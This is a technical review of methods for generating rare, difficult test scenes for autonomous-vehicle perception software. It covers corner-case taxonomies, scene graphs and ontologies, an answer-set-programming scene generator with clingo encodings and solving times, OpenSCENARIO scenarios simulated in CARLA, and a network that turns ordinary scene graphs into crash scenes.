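# Generating corner-case test scenes for autonomous vehicle perception

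## Perception tests, corner cases and scene descriptions

The perception software of an automated vehicle turns raw sensor readings into a description of where the lanes run, which objects stand or move on them, and what kind of thing each object is. The readings come from cameras, radar, and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light and returns a cloud of points. In current vehicles, neural networks trained on recorded examples do most of this work. Other software uses the description to plan and steer, so the car may not brake for a pedestrian who is missing from it. Engineers most need to test perception on rare and difficult scenes, but few recordings of such scenes exist. Researchers are therefore interested in producing them artificially, either by editing a symbolic description of a street or by changing images and scene settings until the software fails.

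### What a perception test consists of

Perception software can describe a scene in several forms. Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues mention object lists, point clouds and occupancy grids (maps of the ground divided into free and occupied cells) in *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*. Single-camera software often returns a copy of the image with every pixel labeled, for example as road, car or person.

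*Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) defines a test case for perception software as a pair (s, i), where s is a sensor input and i is a valid interpretation of it. The tester feeds s to the system under test and compares its output, P(s), with i. Because exact agreement on every pixel is unrealistic, in practice the test passes if the difference is below a small threshold.

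The expected interpretation usually takes the most work to produce. Testers can use an image alone to find crashes, or answers that jump when the image barely changes, but they need the correct answer to tell whether the software's answer is wrong. For a photograph, a person has to trace outlines by hand. People labelled the pixels this way in Cityscapes, a widely used benchmark of street images, and Woodlief and colleagues cite an average of over 90 minutes per image. At that rate, a thousand test images would take more than 1,500 hours, which helps explain why hand-made test suites stay small.

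A simulator avoids the labelling because the program that draws the street already stores the position and class of everything in it. According to Ulbrich and colleagues, a description of a street can be complete and certain only in a simulated world, while any description of a real street is partial and depends on who observed it. Their example is a statue, which the perception systems of their day could not reliably tell from a pedestrian standing still. The drawback of simulation is the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how the system under test behaves on synthetic and on real sensor data. Because of this gap, a failure on a rendered street may be caused by the renderer rather than by a fault in the system.

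### Scenes, scenarios and the shortage of recordings

Research groups used to define "scene" and "scenario" differently. Ulbrich and colleagues proposed the definitions that most later work follows. A scene is a snapshot of the scenery, the things that move or could move, the state of every actor and observer, and how all of these relate to each other. Weather and light count as scenery because they hardly change within a snapshot. A scenario is a succession of scenes. For example, a van at the kerb with a pedestrian half hidden behind it is a scene, and the same pedestrian stepping out over the next two seconds is a scenario. FAME's *Scene* (2024), an entry in a shared taxonomy for automated driving, keeps nearly all of Ulbrich and colleagues' wording.

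A corner case is a scene or scenario that is rare and likely to be hard for the system under test. Ordinary driving yields few of them. Woodlief and colleagues cite a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that automated vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their reliability, and that this would take existing fleets tens or hundreds of years. Strictly, the count would also restart with each new version of the software. Corner cases can be staged, but having a car turn suddenly in front of a fast-moving test vehicle is dangerous and expensive. Some corner cases cannot be in any archive yet, because people keep inventing and modifying the objects that end up on roads, as Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021) observe in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*,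 still describe the standard driving benchmarks as dominated by routine, low-risk scenes.

The shortage affects both training and testing, since the networks learn from the same kind of recordings that testers draw on. Even fairly ordinary scenes can end in a crash. Woodlief and colleagues point to an investigation by the US road-safety regulator into almost a dozen crashes in which a Tesla struck a parked emergency vehicle that had its lights flashing; at least one person died. They also note that Waymo, which operates driverless cars, uses simulation to extend its testing but still regards real driving as necessary for validation.

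A vehicle's operational design domain is of limited use for finding scenes worth testing. Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing*, define this domain as the operating conditions for which engineers designed the driving system, such as roads, weather and speeds. Bogdoll and colleagues (2021) explain that designers write down the conditions they expect, and many corner cases by their nature fall outside that description. A designer can still lay out the domain as a grid of features and values (road type, weather, time of day) and combine them in unusual ways, but no such grid will produce a case that is unusual because of the order of events.

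### Levels of corner case

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte et al., 2019) gives an early definition, in which a corner case is present when there is "a non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". This covers a bear on the road but fits glare, snow and a broken lens rather badly, since none of them is an object in a place.

Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, therefore work with a ladder of levels for camera images, from pixel through domain, object and scene to scenario, in rising order of how hard a case should be to detect. Heidecker and colleagues, in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021), extended the ladder to lidar and radar. Their version splits the pixel level into faults of the hardware and physical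 effects on a working sensor, and groups the levels into layers. The six levels, with one camera example each, are these:

| Layer | Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Hardware | The sensor is faulty | Dead pixels |
| Sensor | Physical | The sensor works, but the measurement is poor | Sunlight at the end of a tunnel overexposes the image |
| Content | Domain | The look or layout of the whole surroundings | A car trained on continental roads arrives in Britain |
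| Content | Object | A thing the software has not met | A bear in a residential street |
| Content | Scene | Familiar things in an odd place or number | A tree lies across the street after a storm |
| Temporal | Scenario | A sequence of events | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

The same corner-case level takes different forms in different sensors. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) reproduces Heidecker's examples for all three sensor types. The physical-level examples for lidar include black cars that disappear, an effect with no close counterpart in a daylight photograph.

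Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) argue in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that the scenario level is partly about behaviour rather than perception. For example, children may run out from between parked cars, and the remedy is to drive past slowly. An image taken while a child is still out of sight does not contain the child, so its expected interpretation should not either. For a pedestrian who is temporarily hidden, Bogdoll and colleagues (2021) keep the person in the description of the sequence and switch the attribute "visible" from true to false.

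The five levels from hardware to scene thus concern perception directly, but they differ in how much work they require from a test designer. A script can add dead pixels and overexposure to existing images, as the 2022 paper by Bogdoll and colleagues notes. At the domain, object and scene levels, someone has to devise a new scene, and the object and scene levels are where a symbolic description of the street is useful.

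The ladder's weakness is that it consists of examples that people find strange. Breitenstein and colleagues classify a rush-hour traffic jam as a scene-level corner case because it contains an unusual quantity of familiar objects. Schmidt and colleagues object that a jam is the normal case for the systems BMW and Daimler already sell for driving under limited conditions, since these operate only in traffic jams. They propose defining a corner case by the training data instead. An input x with correct label y is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training examples. This definition yields two kinds of corner case.

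- In a *semantic* corner case the label is new, P(y) ≈ 0, and so is some part of the image, while the image as a whole still looks ordinary. The bear belongs here.
- In a *covariate* corner case the image as a whole is new, P(x) ≈ 0, but all its labels are familiar, P(y) > 0. A network trained only in fair weather meets this in fog.

On this view, a corner case stops being one as soon as similar examples enter the training set. That seems right, and the ladder cannot express it. But the definition is less precise than the formula makes it look. Hardly any two photographs are identical, so simply counting training images would give almost every new image a probability of zero. The probability has to be estimated from how densely the training data fill the neighbourhood of x, and different methods will identify different images as corner cases. Rarity in the data also doesn't guarantee difficulty.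 A network may well cope with a tree on the road if it recognises trees wherever they are, a possibility that Schmidt and colleagues allow for. The levels are still useful as a checklist of kinds of strangeness, though they are not a measurement.

### Ontologies and scene graphs

To produce a corner case on purpose, a designer has to describe it in a form that a computer can alter. The 2021 paper by Bogdoll and colleagues sketches such a description for a glare scene. It gives the level (physical), the season (winter), the sun (low, over the road) and the visibility (poor), then an oncoming car in the other lane and a pedestrian ahead on the road, moving from left to right. Changing one of these values gives a description of another scene.

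Unlike a plain list, an ontology can rule out nonsensical combinations. It is a machine-readable vocabulary for a domain. Zipfl and colleagues describe it as containing concepts (vehicle, lane), relations between them (a vehicle is *on* a lane), attributes with values, individuals that are instances of the concepts (this particular van), and axioms, which are rules restricting how all of these may combine. The concepts form a hierarchy, so a rule about vehicles also applies to vans.

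A scene graph uses such a vocabulary to describe one scene. Objects are its nodes and relations are its edges. Take a car with a camera that approaches a parked van on a quiet street:

- Nodes: `ego` (the car with the camera), `van1` (a van, 12 m ahead), `ped1` (a pedestrian, 19 m ahead), `lane1`, `bay1` (a parking bay), `walk1` (a sidewalk).
- Edges: `ego` on `lane1`; `van1` on `bay1`; `ped1` on `walk1`; `bay1` beside `lane1`; `walk1` beside `bay1`; `van1` partly hides `ped1`.
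- Rule 1: every vehicle and every pedestrian is on exactly one surface.
- Rule 2: if A partly hides B, then A is nearer to `ego` than B.

If the designer replaces the edge "`ped1` on `walk1`" with "`ped1` on `lane1`", both rules still hold, and the graph describes a pedestrian who emerges from behind the van into the path of the car. If the designer instead moves the pedestrian to 8 m and leaves the other edges alone, Rule 2 fails, because a van cannot hide somebody in front of it. A computer can make thousands of such edits and discard the impossible ones without anyone looking at a picture.

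If the designer added a third rule, that vehicles stand only on lanes or in parking bays, it would exclude every car parked on a sidewalk, which is one of the scene-level corner cases that Breitenstein and colleagues list. A rule based on what usually happens removes the very scenes the exercise is meant to find, so the rules must exclude only what cannot happen. The graph also omits many visual details, such as the colour of the pedestrian's coat, the reflections on the van and the grain of the asphalt. These have to come from another source before a camera-based system can take the test, and an enormous number of images fit the same graph.

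### Realism, coverage and the ways of making tests

Designers of test scenes want to claim that their scenes are realistic, meaning that they could occur, and that the set has good coverage, meaning that it leaves out no important kind of scene. Woodlief and colleagues call a sensor input "conforming" if some arrangement of the real world could have produced it, and they warn that a failure on a non-conforming input is probably a false alarm. The coverage claim has legal weight in some places. In Germany, according to a 2022 paper by Bogdoll and colleagues, developers of vehicles that drive themselves without a human on standby must demonstrate safety against a catalogue of test scenarios. Engineers can measure both realism and coverage, for example with human ratings of realism and counts of the combinations of scene attributes that the tests include.

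Woodlief and colleagues acknowledge that their checks for plausibility also limit how they can edit images. A method with looser checks can produce a wider range of scenes, but when the software fails on one, it is harder to show that the fault lies in the software and not in an implausible scene.

Several kinds of method try to get around this, some starting from human knowledge about streets and others from recorded data. Answer set programming states a problem as logical rules and uses a solver to find all the solutions or the best ones, so it can vary a scene graph without breaking any rule. Designers can also derive a whole scenario from an ontology and run it in a driving simulator, which produces the images and labels. Semantic mutation makes one change to the content of a real recording, such as adding a car, and updates both the sensor input and the expected interpretation. Generative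 networks synthesise a camera image or lidar point cloud to match a given text or layout. Pixel perturbation changes an image's values in ways that should not affect its correct interpretation, and looks for a change that makes the software fail. Search over scene parameters looks for failures by varying numbers that describe the street, such as the position of an object or the height of the sun. Some researchers extend this search to the shape or surface of a physical object that they can build and put on the road.

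## Varying a scene graph with logical rules

A designer who edits a scene graph by hand has to think of every edit and decide how much of the scene to leave unchanged. In *Semantically Guided Scene Generation via Contextual Reasoning and Algebraic Measures*, Bozzato, Eiter and colleagues (2023) use a logic solver for both tasks. The solver looks for variants of a recorded scene's graph that meet three requirements. A variant must be realistic, meaning that it doesn't contradict an ontology of road traffic. It must be interesting, meaning that it satisfies a written condition describing something dangerous or hard for the system under test, such as a cat in the middle of the street. It must also differ from the recorded scene as little as possible.

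The last requirement, that the solver change the recording as little as possible, helps keep the scene plausible. No ontology covers everything that makes a street plausible, so without this requirement the solver could meet the first two with an odd collection of objects that breaks no rule. Keeping edits to a minimum leaves everything unrelated to the danger as it was in the recording.

The researchers want such scenes to train networks as well as test them. *Contextual Reasoning for Scene Generation* (2023), a technical report by the same four people, including Bozzato and Eiter, gives more detail.

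### The recorded scenes and the base ontology

In *Towards Leveraging Commonsense Knowledge for Autonomous Driving*, Nag Chowdhury, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (2021) worked with a knowledge graph of 8,343 scenes from PandaSet, a public dataset of recorded drives. The graph stores facts in the form subject, relation, object, such as that scene 1 includes a car and that the car is at a parking area. They linked the graph to about 1,000 common-sense statements from general-purpose collections, for example that a bus is more efficient than a car.

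Bozzato and colleagues rebuilt and slightly extended this material to make their base ontology. It has more than 3 million axioms covering 41 concepts, more than 100 scenes and more than 50,000 objects. The axioms include both facts about individual objects, such as `Child(i2)` (i2 is a child), and general rules, such as `Child ⊑ Human` (every child is a human).

Only the ontology's general rules can make an edit impossible. With 41 concepts, there cannot be very many of these rules, so nearly all of the 3 million axioms must be facts about particular objects. Some of the general statements, such as the one that buses are efficient, also exclude no scenes. The number of axioms is therefore a poor guide to how tightly the ontology restricts the variants. Whether logically consistent variants are realistic is a separate question.

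### Rules with exceptions

Bozzato and colleagues mention that traffic signs usually do not move, as an example of the knowledge that keeps a variant realistic. An ordinary logical rule cannot express "usually" because it allows no exceptions. The rule about where vehicles may park, from the earlier street example, had the same problem.

Defeasible rules can solve this problem. They hold by default but give way where more specific information contradicts them. The scene generator uses a system of such rules called a multi-relational contextualized knowledge repository (MR-CKR), which Bozzato, Eiter and Kiesel (2021) developed in *Reasoning on Multi-Relational Contextual Hierarchies via Answer Set Programming with Algebraic Measures*. It stores knowledge in contexts, each of which holds the statements that apply in one kind of situation. The contexts are ordered from general to specific, and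 each inherits the statements of the more general ones above it.

The standard example in the 2023 papers involves a dog. A general context c1 contains the defeasible rule that dogs are not dangerous animals. A narrower context c2, which we can think of as the side of a crowded street, contains the strict rule that dogs are dangerous animals and the fact that d is a dog.

1. By inheritance, the default from c1 applies to d in c2, so d is not dangerous.
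2. By the strict rule in c2, d is dangerous. The two conclusions contradict each other.
3. The system may resolve the contradiction by assuming that d is an exception to the default. Bozzato and colleagues call this a clashing assumption.
4. The assumption needs a justification, in the form of facts that hold in c2 and are incompatible with the default for d. The facts that d is a dog and that d is a dangerous animal are enough.
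5. The default therefore lapses for d in c2. In c1 it stays in force.

Without step 4, the system could get around any default simply by declaring an exception. If the rule in c2 were only a default, it would still take priority over the rule in c1, because the system prefers to make exceptions to the more general rule.

"Multi-relational" means that there can be several such orders at once. In the 2021 paper, Bozzato and colleagues use the example of a company with one order from worldwide to local rules and another from older to newer ones. In 2019 a worldwide default puts supervisors in electronics, and a branch default has them work on site. In 2020 the branch moves them to robotics and remote work. The system infers that a supervisor at a local office works in electronics on site in 2019, and in robotics remotely in 2020. The 2020 result still holds in 2021, when no rules are added,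 because newer and more local defaults take precedence.

For driving, the paper sketches an order of locations from general scenes to city scenes to town scenes, so that a rule can hold in general but fail in a town. The parking rule could be such a default, with exceptions in a context for streets where drivers do leave cars on the sidewalk. This handles "usually" better than a strict rule or no rule, but somebody still has to foresee the exception and write the context for it.

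### One context per diagnosis

The narrowest contexts in the scene generator describe what the new scenes should contain. Bozzato and colleagues call each description a diagnosis because it ideally comes from an engineer who has looked at where a network performs poorly. For example, if a car stops in the wrong place when a street has both a stop sign and a painted stop line, the engineer would want more scenes with both.

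In the technical report, Bozzato and colleagues use five diagnoses, with one context for each:

| Context | What the scene must contain | Why it may be hard or dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Something that glides on wheels | Lack of examples |
| C2 | A child | Children behave less predictably than other people |
| C3 | A rolling container and no human | The container moves unpredictably |
| C4 | A sign and smoke | Smoke makes the sign harder to recognise |
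| C5 | A sign and a stop-line marking | The network handles stopping at the line badly |

The workshop paper describes only the child and the rolling container. Its worked example gives the container's context as C2 in one sentence and C3 in the next, while the technical report uses C3 throughout.

Two more contexts sit above these five and determine which edits are possible. The upper one, the exchange context, holds deliberately contradictory defaults. For every class C that may change, one default is that each object joins C and another is that it does not, and a matching pair covers leaving C. The base context below it contains the ontology, the recorded scene and a strict rule that no object can both join and not join. In each of the five diagnosis contexts, one default of every pair must therefore be overridden. Neither default is more specific than the other, so neither takes priority,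 and each consistent set of choices across all the pairs describes one candidate scene.

A last rule makes the edits take effect:

(ORIG_C ⊓ NODEL_C) ⊔ ADD_C ⊑ C

Here ⊓ means "and" and ⊔ means "or". An object is in class C if it was there originally and has not left, or if it has joined.

Used this way, the defaults are just switches. The dog and the order of locations illustrate what the formalism can express, but neither is used in the prototype's five diagnoses.

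### How the solver finds the variants

CKRew, a translation program from the authors' earlier work, turns the contexts and defaults into answer set programming. A general-purpose solver called clingo then looks for solutions. In simplified notation, and for a single context, the switch for joining a class consists of two rules:

```
add(X,C)   :- object(X), class(C), not noadd(X,C).
noadd(X,C) :- object(X), class(C), not add(X,C).
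```

`:-` means "if", and `not` means that the statement after it can't be derived from the program. Under the first rule, X joins C unless it can be derived that X doesn't join. Under the second, X stays out of C unless it can be derived that X joins.

Answer set programming resolves this apparent circularity by defining exactly which sets of statements count as solutions. To check a candidate set, one first deletes every rule with a `not` condition that the candidate violates. One then removes the remaining `not` conditions and derives everything that follows from the rules that are left. The candidate is an answer set if the derived set is identical to it.

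This example has one object, i1, and one class, and omits the object and class facts. If the candidate contains only `add`, the second rule is removed and the first becomes an unconditional fact. The result is `add` again, so the candidate passes. The candidate with only `noadd` passes in the same way. An empty candidate fails because both rules remain and produce both statements. A candidate with both statements fails because both rules are removed and nothing follows. There are therefore exactly two answer sets, one in which i1 is added to the class and one in which it is not.

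The program has a similar pair of rules for leaving a class, and further rules work out what is in the edited scene:

```
in(X,C)     :- original(X,C), not del(X,C).
in(X,C)     :- add(X,C).
in(X,human) :- in(X,child).
```

The third line is the ontology's rule that children are human. If an object is a child after the edits, the program always derives that it is also a human.

So far any edit is allowed that the ontology does not forbid. Strong constraints, which are rules with nothing to the left of the `:-`, throw out every answer set that satisfies the condition on the right. For C3 they are:

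```
found :- in(X,rollingContainer).
:- not found.
:- in(X,human).
```

The second line throws out scenes without a rolling container, and the third throws out scenes with a human in them.

Even a scene with four objects and three classes that may change has about 16.8 million settings per context. There are twelve pairs of object and class, and each pair has one switch for joining and one for leaving, which makes 24 switches. Clingo uses the constraints to discard large groups of settings together instead of checking each one, which is the main reason for stating the problem in this form.

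### The cost of an edit

Many of the remaining scenes differ from the recording more than they need to. Bozzato and colleagues therefore define the distance between two scenes as the lowest total weight of the edits that turn one into the other. They express this distance as an algebraic measure, which evaluates a formula to give each answer set a value.

The formula has one factor for each class c and object i:

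addition(c, i) \* cost(Add) + ¬addition(c, i)

and a matching factor for deletions. The operations "+" and "\*" do not have their everyday meaning. They belong to a semiring, a set of values with one operation in the role of plus and another in the role of times. In the semiring that the authors chose, "+" takes the smaller of two numbers and "\*" adds them. A true statement has the value 0 and a false one the value ∞.

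With cost(Add) = 1, the factor works out like this:

- If i joins c, its value is min(0 + 1, ∞) = 1.
- If i does not join c, its value is min(∞ + 1, 0) = 0.

The complete formula multiplies all the factors together. Since "times" here means addition, the result is the sum of the costs of all edits.

The advantage of algebraic measures is that the same apparatus can answer quite different questions. With ordinary natural numbers as the semiring and the constant 1 as the formula, for instance, it counts the answer sets. For a plain sum of costs this generality isn't needed. Most solvers cannot optimise algebraic measures anyway, so the authors convert the formula into weak constraints, which clingo supports:

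```
:~ add(X,C). [1,add,X,C]
:~ del(X,C). [1,del,X,C]
```

An answer set that meets the condition of a weak constraint remains valid but receives a penalty, which is the first entry in the brackets. The other entries identify the edit. Clingo counts penalties with identical entries only once, so the entries must include the object and the class for each edit to be penalized separately. Clingo searches for the answer set with the lowest total penalty.

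The prototype gives every addition and every deletion a cost of 1. This is simple, but it measures changes to a list of labels rather than to the picture, so removing a truck that fills half the camera image has the same cost as removing a pedestrian far down the road. The paper mentions higher costs for more complex objects as a later option.

### Two children, a car and a rolling container

The worked example has four objects. Objects i2 and i3 are children, i4 is a car, and i1 has no class. The target is C3, which has a rolling container and no human.

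| Edits | Rolling container? | Free of humans? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 0 |
| i1 becomes a rolling container | Yes | No | 1 |
| i2 and i3 leave Child | No | Yes | 2 |
| i1 becomes a rolling container, i2 leaves Child | Yes | No | 2 |
| i1 becomes a rolling container, i2 and i3 leave Child | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| As in the row above, and i4 leaves Car | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| i1 and i4 become rolling containers, i2 and i3 leave Child | Yes | Yes | 4 |

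The strong constraints eliminate the first four rows. The last two rows satisfy the diagnosis, but each includes an edit that the diagnosis does not require. No solution can have a cost below 3, because i2 and i3 must both leave Child and at least one object must become a rolling container. The ontology classifies every child as a human, and the recording contains no rolling container. The variant for C3 consists of the rolling container i1 and the car i4.

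Bozzato and colleagues call this one of the possible scenes, and there are others with the same cost. If both children leave the class Child and i2 becomes the rolling container instead of i1, the cost is again two deletions and one addition, but a child has turned into the container. If the car i4 becomes the container, the cost is also 3, and i4 is both a car and a rolling container. Only a general rule that nothing can be both would prevent this, because i4 would then have to leave Car as well, raising the cost to 4. The example therefore depends on someone adding this rule to the ontology.

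The same run also produces variants for the other contexts. C2 requires a child, and the recording already has two, so the lowest-cost variant is the recording itself, at cost 0. If none of the required classes includes another, C1 costs 1 and C4 and C5 cost 2 each, for a total of 8 across all five contexts. Edits in one context don't affect another, so minimizing the total minimizes the cost of each. The result is one scene per diagnosis. To get twenty different scenes with a rolling container, an engineer would have to request the other solutions that tie for the lowest cost and those with higher costs, or start from twenty recordings.

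The origin of an object like i1 is unclear. Objects in the base ontology are annotated with their type, so every object in a recorded scene should presumably have a class from the start. An addition then needs either an unused name with no class or an existing object that takes on a second class.

### Solving time

Recorded scenes are much larger than the example, and CKRew's original translation does not scale to them. To support elaborate relations between contexts and arbitrary defaults, it includes rules that test, for each default and each object, whether an exception is justified. Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. In the 2021 paper, Bozzato and colleagues place the task of deciding what follows in every preferred solution in the complexity class Π₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

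The scene generator needs very little of this. Because the base ontology is consistent, leaving an object unchanged cannot cause a contradiction, so each switch is a choice between two options. Bozzato and colleagues therefore replaced the general encoding of the switches with a specialised one using pairs of rules like `add` and `noadd` above.

They compared the two encodings on one randomly chosen scene, using 1 to 20 of its objects and 1 to 5 contexts. Clingo ran on three parallel threads, with a limit of 120 seconds per problem.

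- With the general encoding and one context, solving time rose quickly but was still manageable at 20 objects. With five contexts, solving was already slow at ten objects.
- With the specialised encoding, solving took far less than a second even for 20 objects and five contexts. The full scene, with more than 300 objects, took about 0.67 seconds.

There is a similar gap in the number of rules. Before it searches, clingo replaces the variables in each rule with actual objects, which is called grounding. According to Bozzato and colleagues, grounding produced around 80,000 rules with the specialised encoding, but with the general one it passed half a million and did not finish.

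These times exclude building and translating the contexts, which added less than a second in the comparison. If other scenes behave like this one, solving a hundred of them would take little more than a minute. That is fast enough for practical use, but the evidence comes from one scene with five very simple diagnoses. The authors expect that more complex conditions and larger ontologies would also be feasible, but did not test this. The specialised encoding is fast because it drops the general treatment of exceptions. A project that treated dogs as dangerous only beside crowded streets would need some of that treatment back, and the timings don't show how much time that would add.

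### The limits of the prototype

The prototype changes only which objects belong to which classes. It cannot change the edges of the scene graph, so it cannot generate the earlier example of the pedestrian behind the parked van. This is a serious gap, because the paper gives a partly hidden pedestrian crossing the road as a typical case that recordings lack. The five diagnoses also omit the paper's example of a complex scene, a child walking a dog on a rainy evening.

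The lack of geometry also weakens the prototype's existing diagnoses. C4 is dangerous because smoke can make a sign hard to recognise, but its condition requires only that a sign and smoke be in the same scene. The smoke may be fifty metres behind the sign or on the other side of the road. Similarly, the container in C3 belongs to the class of rolling containers, but it need not be rolling or near the car's path.

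In the technical report, Bozzato and colleagues define three further kinds of edit and their costs. An edit could move an object, change its properties, or replace it with a related object. Moving an object, for example so that it overlaps with another, would have either a fixed cost or one proportional to the distance. The cost of replacing an object would be the number of axioms needed to connect both classes to a common superclass. Replacing a tiger with a hedgehog would cost 2, because it takes one axiom to classify each as a dangerous animal. Replacements would be possible only within a sensible superclass, such as vehicles, animals or street signs.

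According to the paper, these edits could be added without problems. This is plausible for properties and exchanges but seems optimistic for movement, since the program would need positions, sizes and lines of sight to work out whether one object hides another. Grounding works poorly with fine-grained numbers because every possible value adds more rules.

The output also needs more work before it can serve as a perception test. raki123's page for the prototype's code, *Scene Modification with MR-CKR and ASP*, describes the final step as a clingo run that prints the modifications each context requires. The list gives part of the expected interpretation, the kinds of object present, but no outlines and no image or point cloud. Someone would have to decide where the rolling container stands, then render the scene or edit the original recording. Ontologies written for simulation have an advantage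 here.

The experiments did not use a network, so the five diagnoses are assumptions about what a network would find hard. As future work, Bozzato and colleagues would like to derive diagnoses from inputs on which a network did poorly, generate images from the new descriptions, and measure how much training on those images helps. The method finds small, consistent edits quickly, but it is still unknown whether those edits lead to images on which perception software fails.

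There is no sign that anyone has taken these steps. The prototype's catalogue entry on AI4Europe, a European platform for sharing AI tools, is titled *Scene Modification with MR-CKR and ASP* and cites only the 2021 paper and the 2023 technical report. Searches for the papers' titles found copies and records of the same work but no outside user of the code, although they could have missed a follow-up under a different title. Bozzato has continued to work on the logic of exceptions. His 2023 and 2024 papers in the computer science bibliography dblp include several on defeasible reasoning with prototypes, which are descriptions of typical members of a class. *Defeasible Reasoning in Description Logics with Prototype Descriptions* (Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, 2026) continues that work.

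## From ontologies and edited graphs to simulated scenes

The prototype of Bozzato and colleagues produces only a list of the objects on a street. A simulator also needs a 3D model of each object, its position and heading on a particular map, a speed for everything that moves, a condition that starts each event, and numerical values for the sun, rain and fog. Existing methods differ mainly in whether these details come from a human designer, a trained neural network or a logic solver.

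The industry association ASAM publishes OpenSCENARIO, a standard format for describing what happens in a driving simulation. Most of the methods output their results in this format and run them in CARLA, a free driving simulator that can record what a car's cameras and lidar would pick up.

### A master ontology for scenario files

In 2022, Bogdoll and colleagues presented a master ontology from which a designer can derive a separate ontology for each scenario. It has 100 classes, 53 object properties (relations between two things), 44 data properties (relations between a thing and a value such as a number), 67 ready-made individuals and 683 axioms. All the classes come from the OpenSCENARIO documentation except those for the levels of corner case, so the ontology is closer to a vocabulary for a file format than to a theory of traffic. The paper describes the axioms as governing how the parts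 of a scenario fit together, and does not indicate that they would reject an impossible street.

An OpenSCENARIO file is organized like the script of a play. An opening section, Init, gives the starting positions, speeds and weather. The story that follows is divided into acts. Each act contains maneuver groups, which name the actors and contain their maneuvers. Maneuvers are made up of events, and events contain actions such as changing lane or speed. Each act and event has a start trigger, such as a car coming within 15 metres of a pedestrian.

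*Ontology-based corner case scenario simulation for autonomous driving* (Guneshka, 2022) describes a generator that builds this structure for designers, so they don't need to know anything about ontologies. The generator is a Python library with functions such as `newPedestrian` and `newFog`. It creates the individuals and links them, starting with the objects and ending with the whole scenario, because each part refers to parts that must already exist.

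One of the scenarios has a car drive into a sudden bank of dense fog. It takes shape as follows:

1. The designer takes the default car from the master ontology and gives it a speed and a starting point, which consists of a road number, a lane number and a distance along the lane.
2. The designer describes a new environment: the time of day, the brightness, height and direction of the sun, the precipitation, the friction of the road, and a fog with a certain visual range.
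3. A start trigger makes this environment replace the old one once the car has travelled 70 metres.
4. A further event changes the car's speed after the fog has appeared. Its only purpose is to keep the simulation running long enough to show the result. A stop trigger ends the story after 30 seconds.
5. The generator writes all this as 27 new individuals, which join the 67 from the master ontology.
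6. A converter reads the new ontology from the story down to the single actions and writes an OpenSCENARIO file. A program called ScenarioRunner then plays the file in CARLA.

The designer sets every number in this scenario, and some were hard to find. Guneshka had no map of CARLA's road numbers and had to place vehicles at random until they appeared on the right street. In another scenario, a car overtakes and cuts in very close, and finding positions that made the gap small enough took repeated trials.

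The choice of 3D models was also limited. Guneshka wanted a tree in the middle of the road but could not add new models to CARLA in time, so a vending machine from CARLA's own library falls onto the road instead. Being limited to existing models is a serious restriction for object-level corner cases, which are meant to test the software on objects that are new to it.

The ontology does allow some automatic reasoning. In Guneshka's version, a reasoner (a program that draws conclusions from an ontology) can classify a scenario with an unknown object as an object-level corner case. But unlike answer set programming, this reasoner treats anything missing from the description as unknown rather than false. It cannot infer that a street is free of people from a description that lists none, so a condition like "a rolling container and no human" would need an explicit statement that nobody is there.

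Bogdoll and colleagues showed ten scenarios that together cover every level of corner case. Eight are separate designs, including ten pedestrians running along the road, falling traffic signs, and a cyclist swerving in the opposite lane. The other two combine existing designs. According to Guneshka, combining usually works if both scenarios use the same street and nothing starts in the same place. A script produces the dead-pixel scenario, which has no ontology of its own.

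The researchers evaluated the simulations qualitatively, by checking that each one matched its description. They did not run a perception system on any of the ten, so it is unknown whether the fog or the vending machine would have caused one to fail. Some of the scenarios also have little to do with perception. For example, a car that cuts in too close is easy to see but hard to react to.

Herrmann, Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications*, start from the perception network instead. Their ontology describes the surroundings in which the network must work, including features that matter particularly for neural networks. Engineers can use it to decide what a test dataset should contain before they generate any images. The group demonstrated this with a synthetic dataset for a case similar to the tests of Euro NCAP, the European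 safety rating programme for new cars. Bogdoll and colleagues report that the ontology has 22 parts and can describe partly hidden pedestrians, but is not public. They add that it is unclear whether it can describe events over time or needs a new ontology for every frame.

### Networks that edit scene graphs

A designer who uses the master ontology has to think of each corner case. *CC-SGG* (Drayson, Panagiotaki and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a neural network to turn the graph of an ordinary scene into that of a corner case. It defines a corner case as a crash or near-miss, not as a scene in which perception fails.

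They made their training data in CARLA, from scripted scenarios that each lead up to a crash or near-miss. The scripts follow CARLA's own driving challenge and a list of typical pre-crash situations from the US road-safety regulator, with some motorway merging and lane changes added. The graph of the last frame in each scenario is the corner case, and the graphs of earlier frames are regular scenes. The network learns to get from the regular graph to the corner case:

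1. A program takes the objects in the regular graph and adds every relation that the ontology allows between them. A cyclist may be in a lane or on the pavement, in front of the car or to its left, at a safe or an unsafe distance.
2. For each possible relation, the network estimates the probability that it belongs in the corner-case graph.
3. The program keeps the relations whose probability is above a threshold of 0.436.
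4. In CARLA, the other road users start where they were in the regular scene and head for the places that the new relations describe. "Unsafe" means 1.5 metres from the car and "safe" means 10 metres. The program times their movement so that they arrive when the car does.

The probability in step 2 is

ŷ = σ(MLP(h₁ ‖ p ‖ h₂))

where h₁ and h₂ are numbers that summarise the two objects and their neighbours in the graph, p stands for the relation, and ‖ joins the three together. MLP is a small neural network, and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1.

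Drayson and colleagues tested the network on a tenth of their data, and 89.9% of its predictions were correct. Of the relations the network chose, 84.2% were also in the scripted corner case (precision), and it found 88.8% of the scripted relations (recall). These scores measure how well the network reproduces the endings that people wrote. Drayson and colleagues don't say whether frames from one scenario could end up in both the training and the test data. If they could, the test was easier than it looks, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

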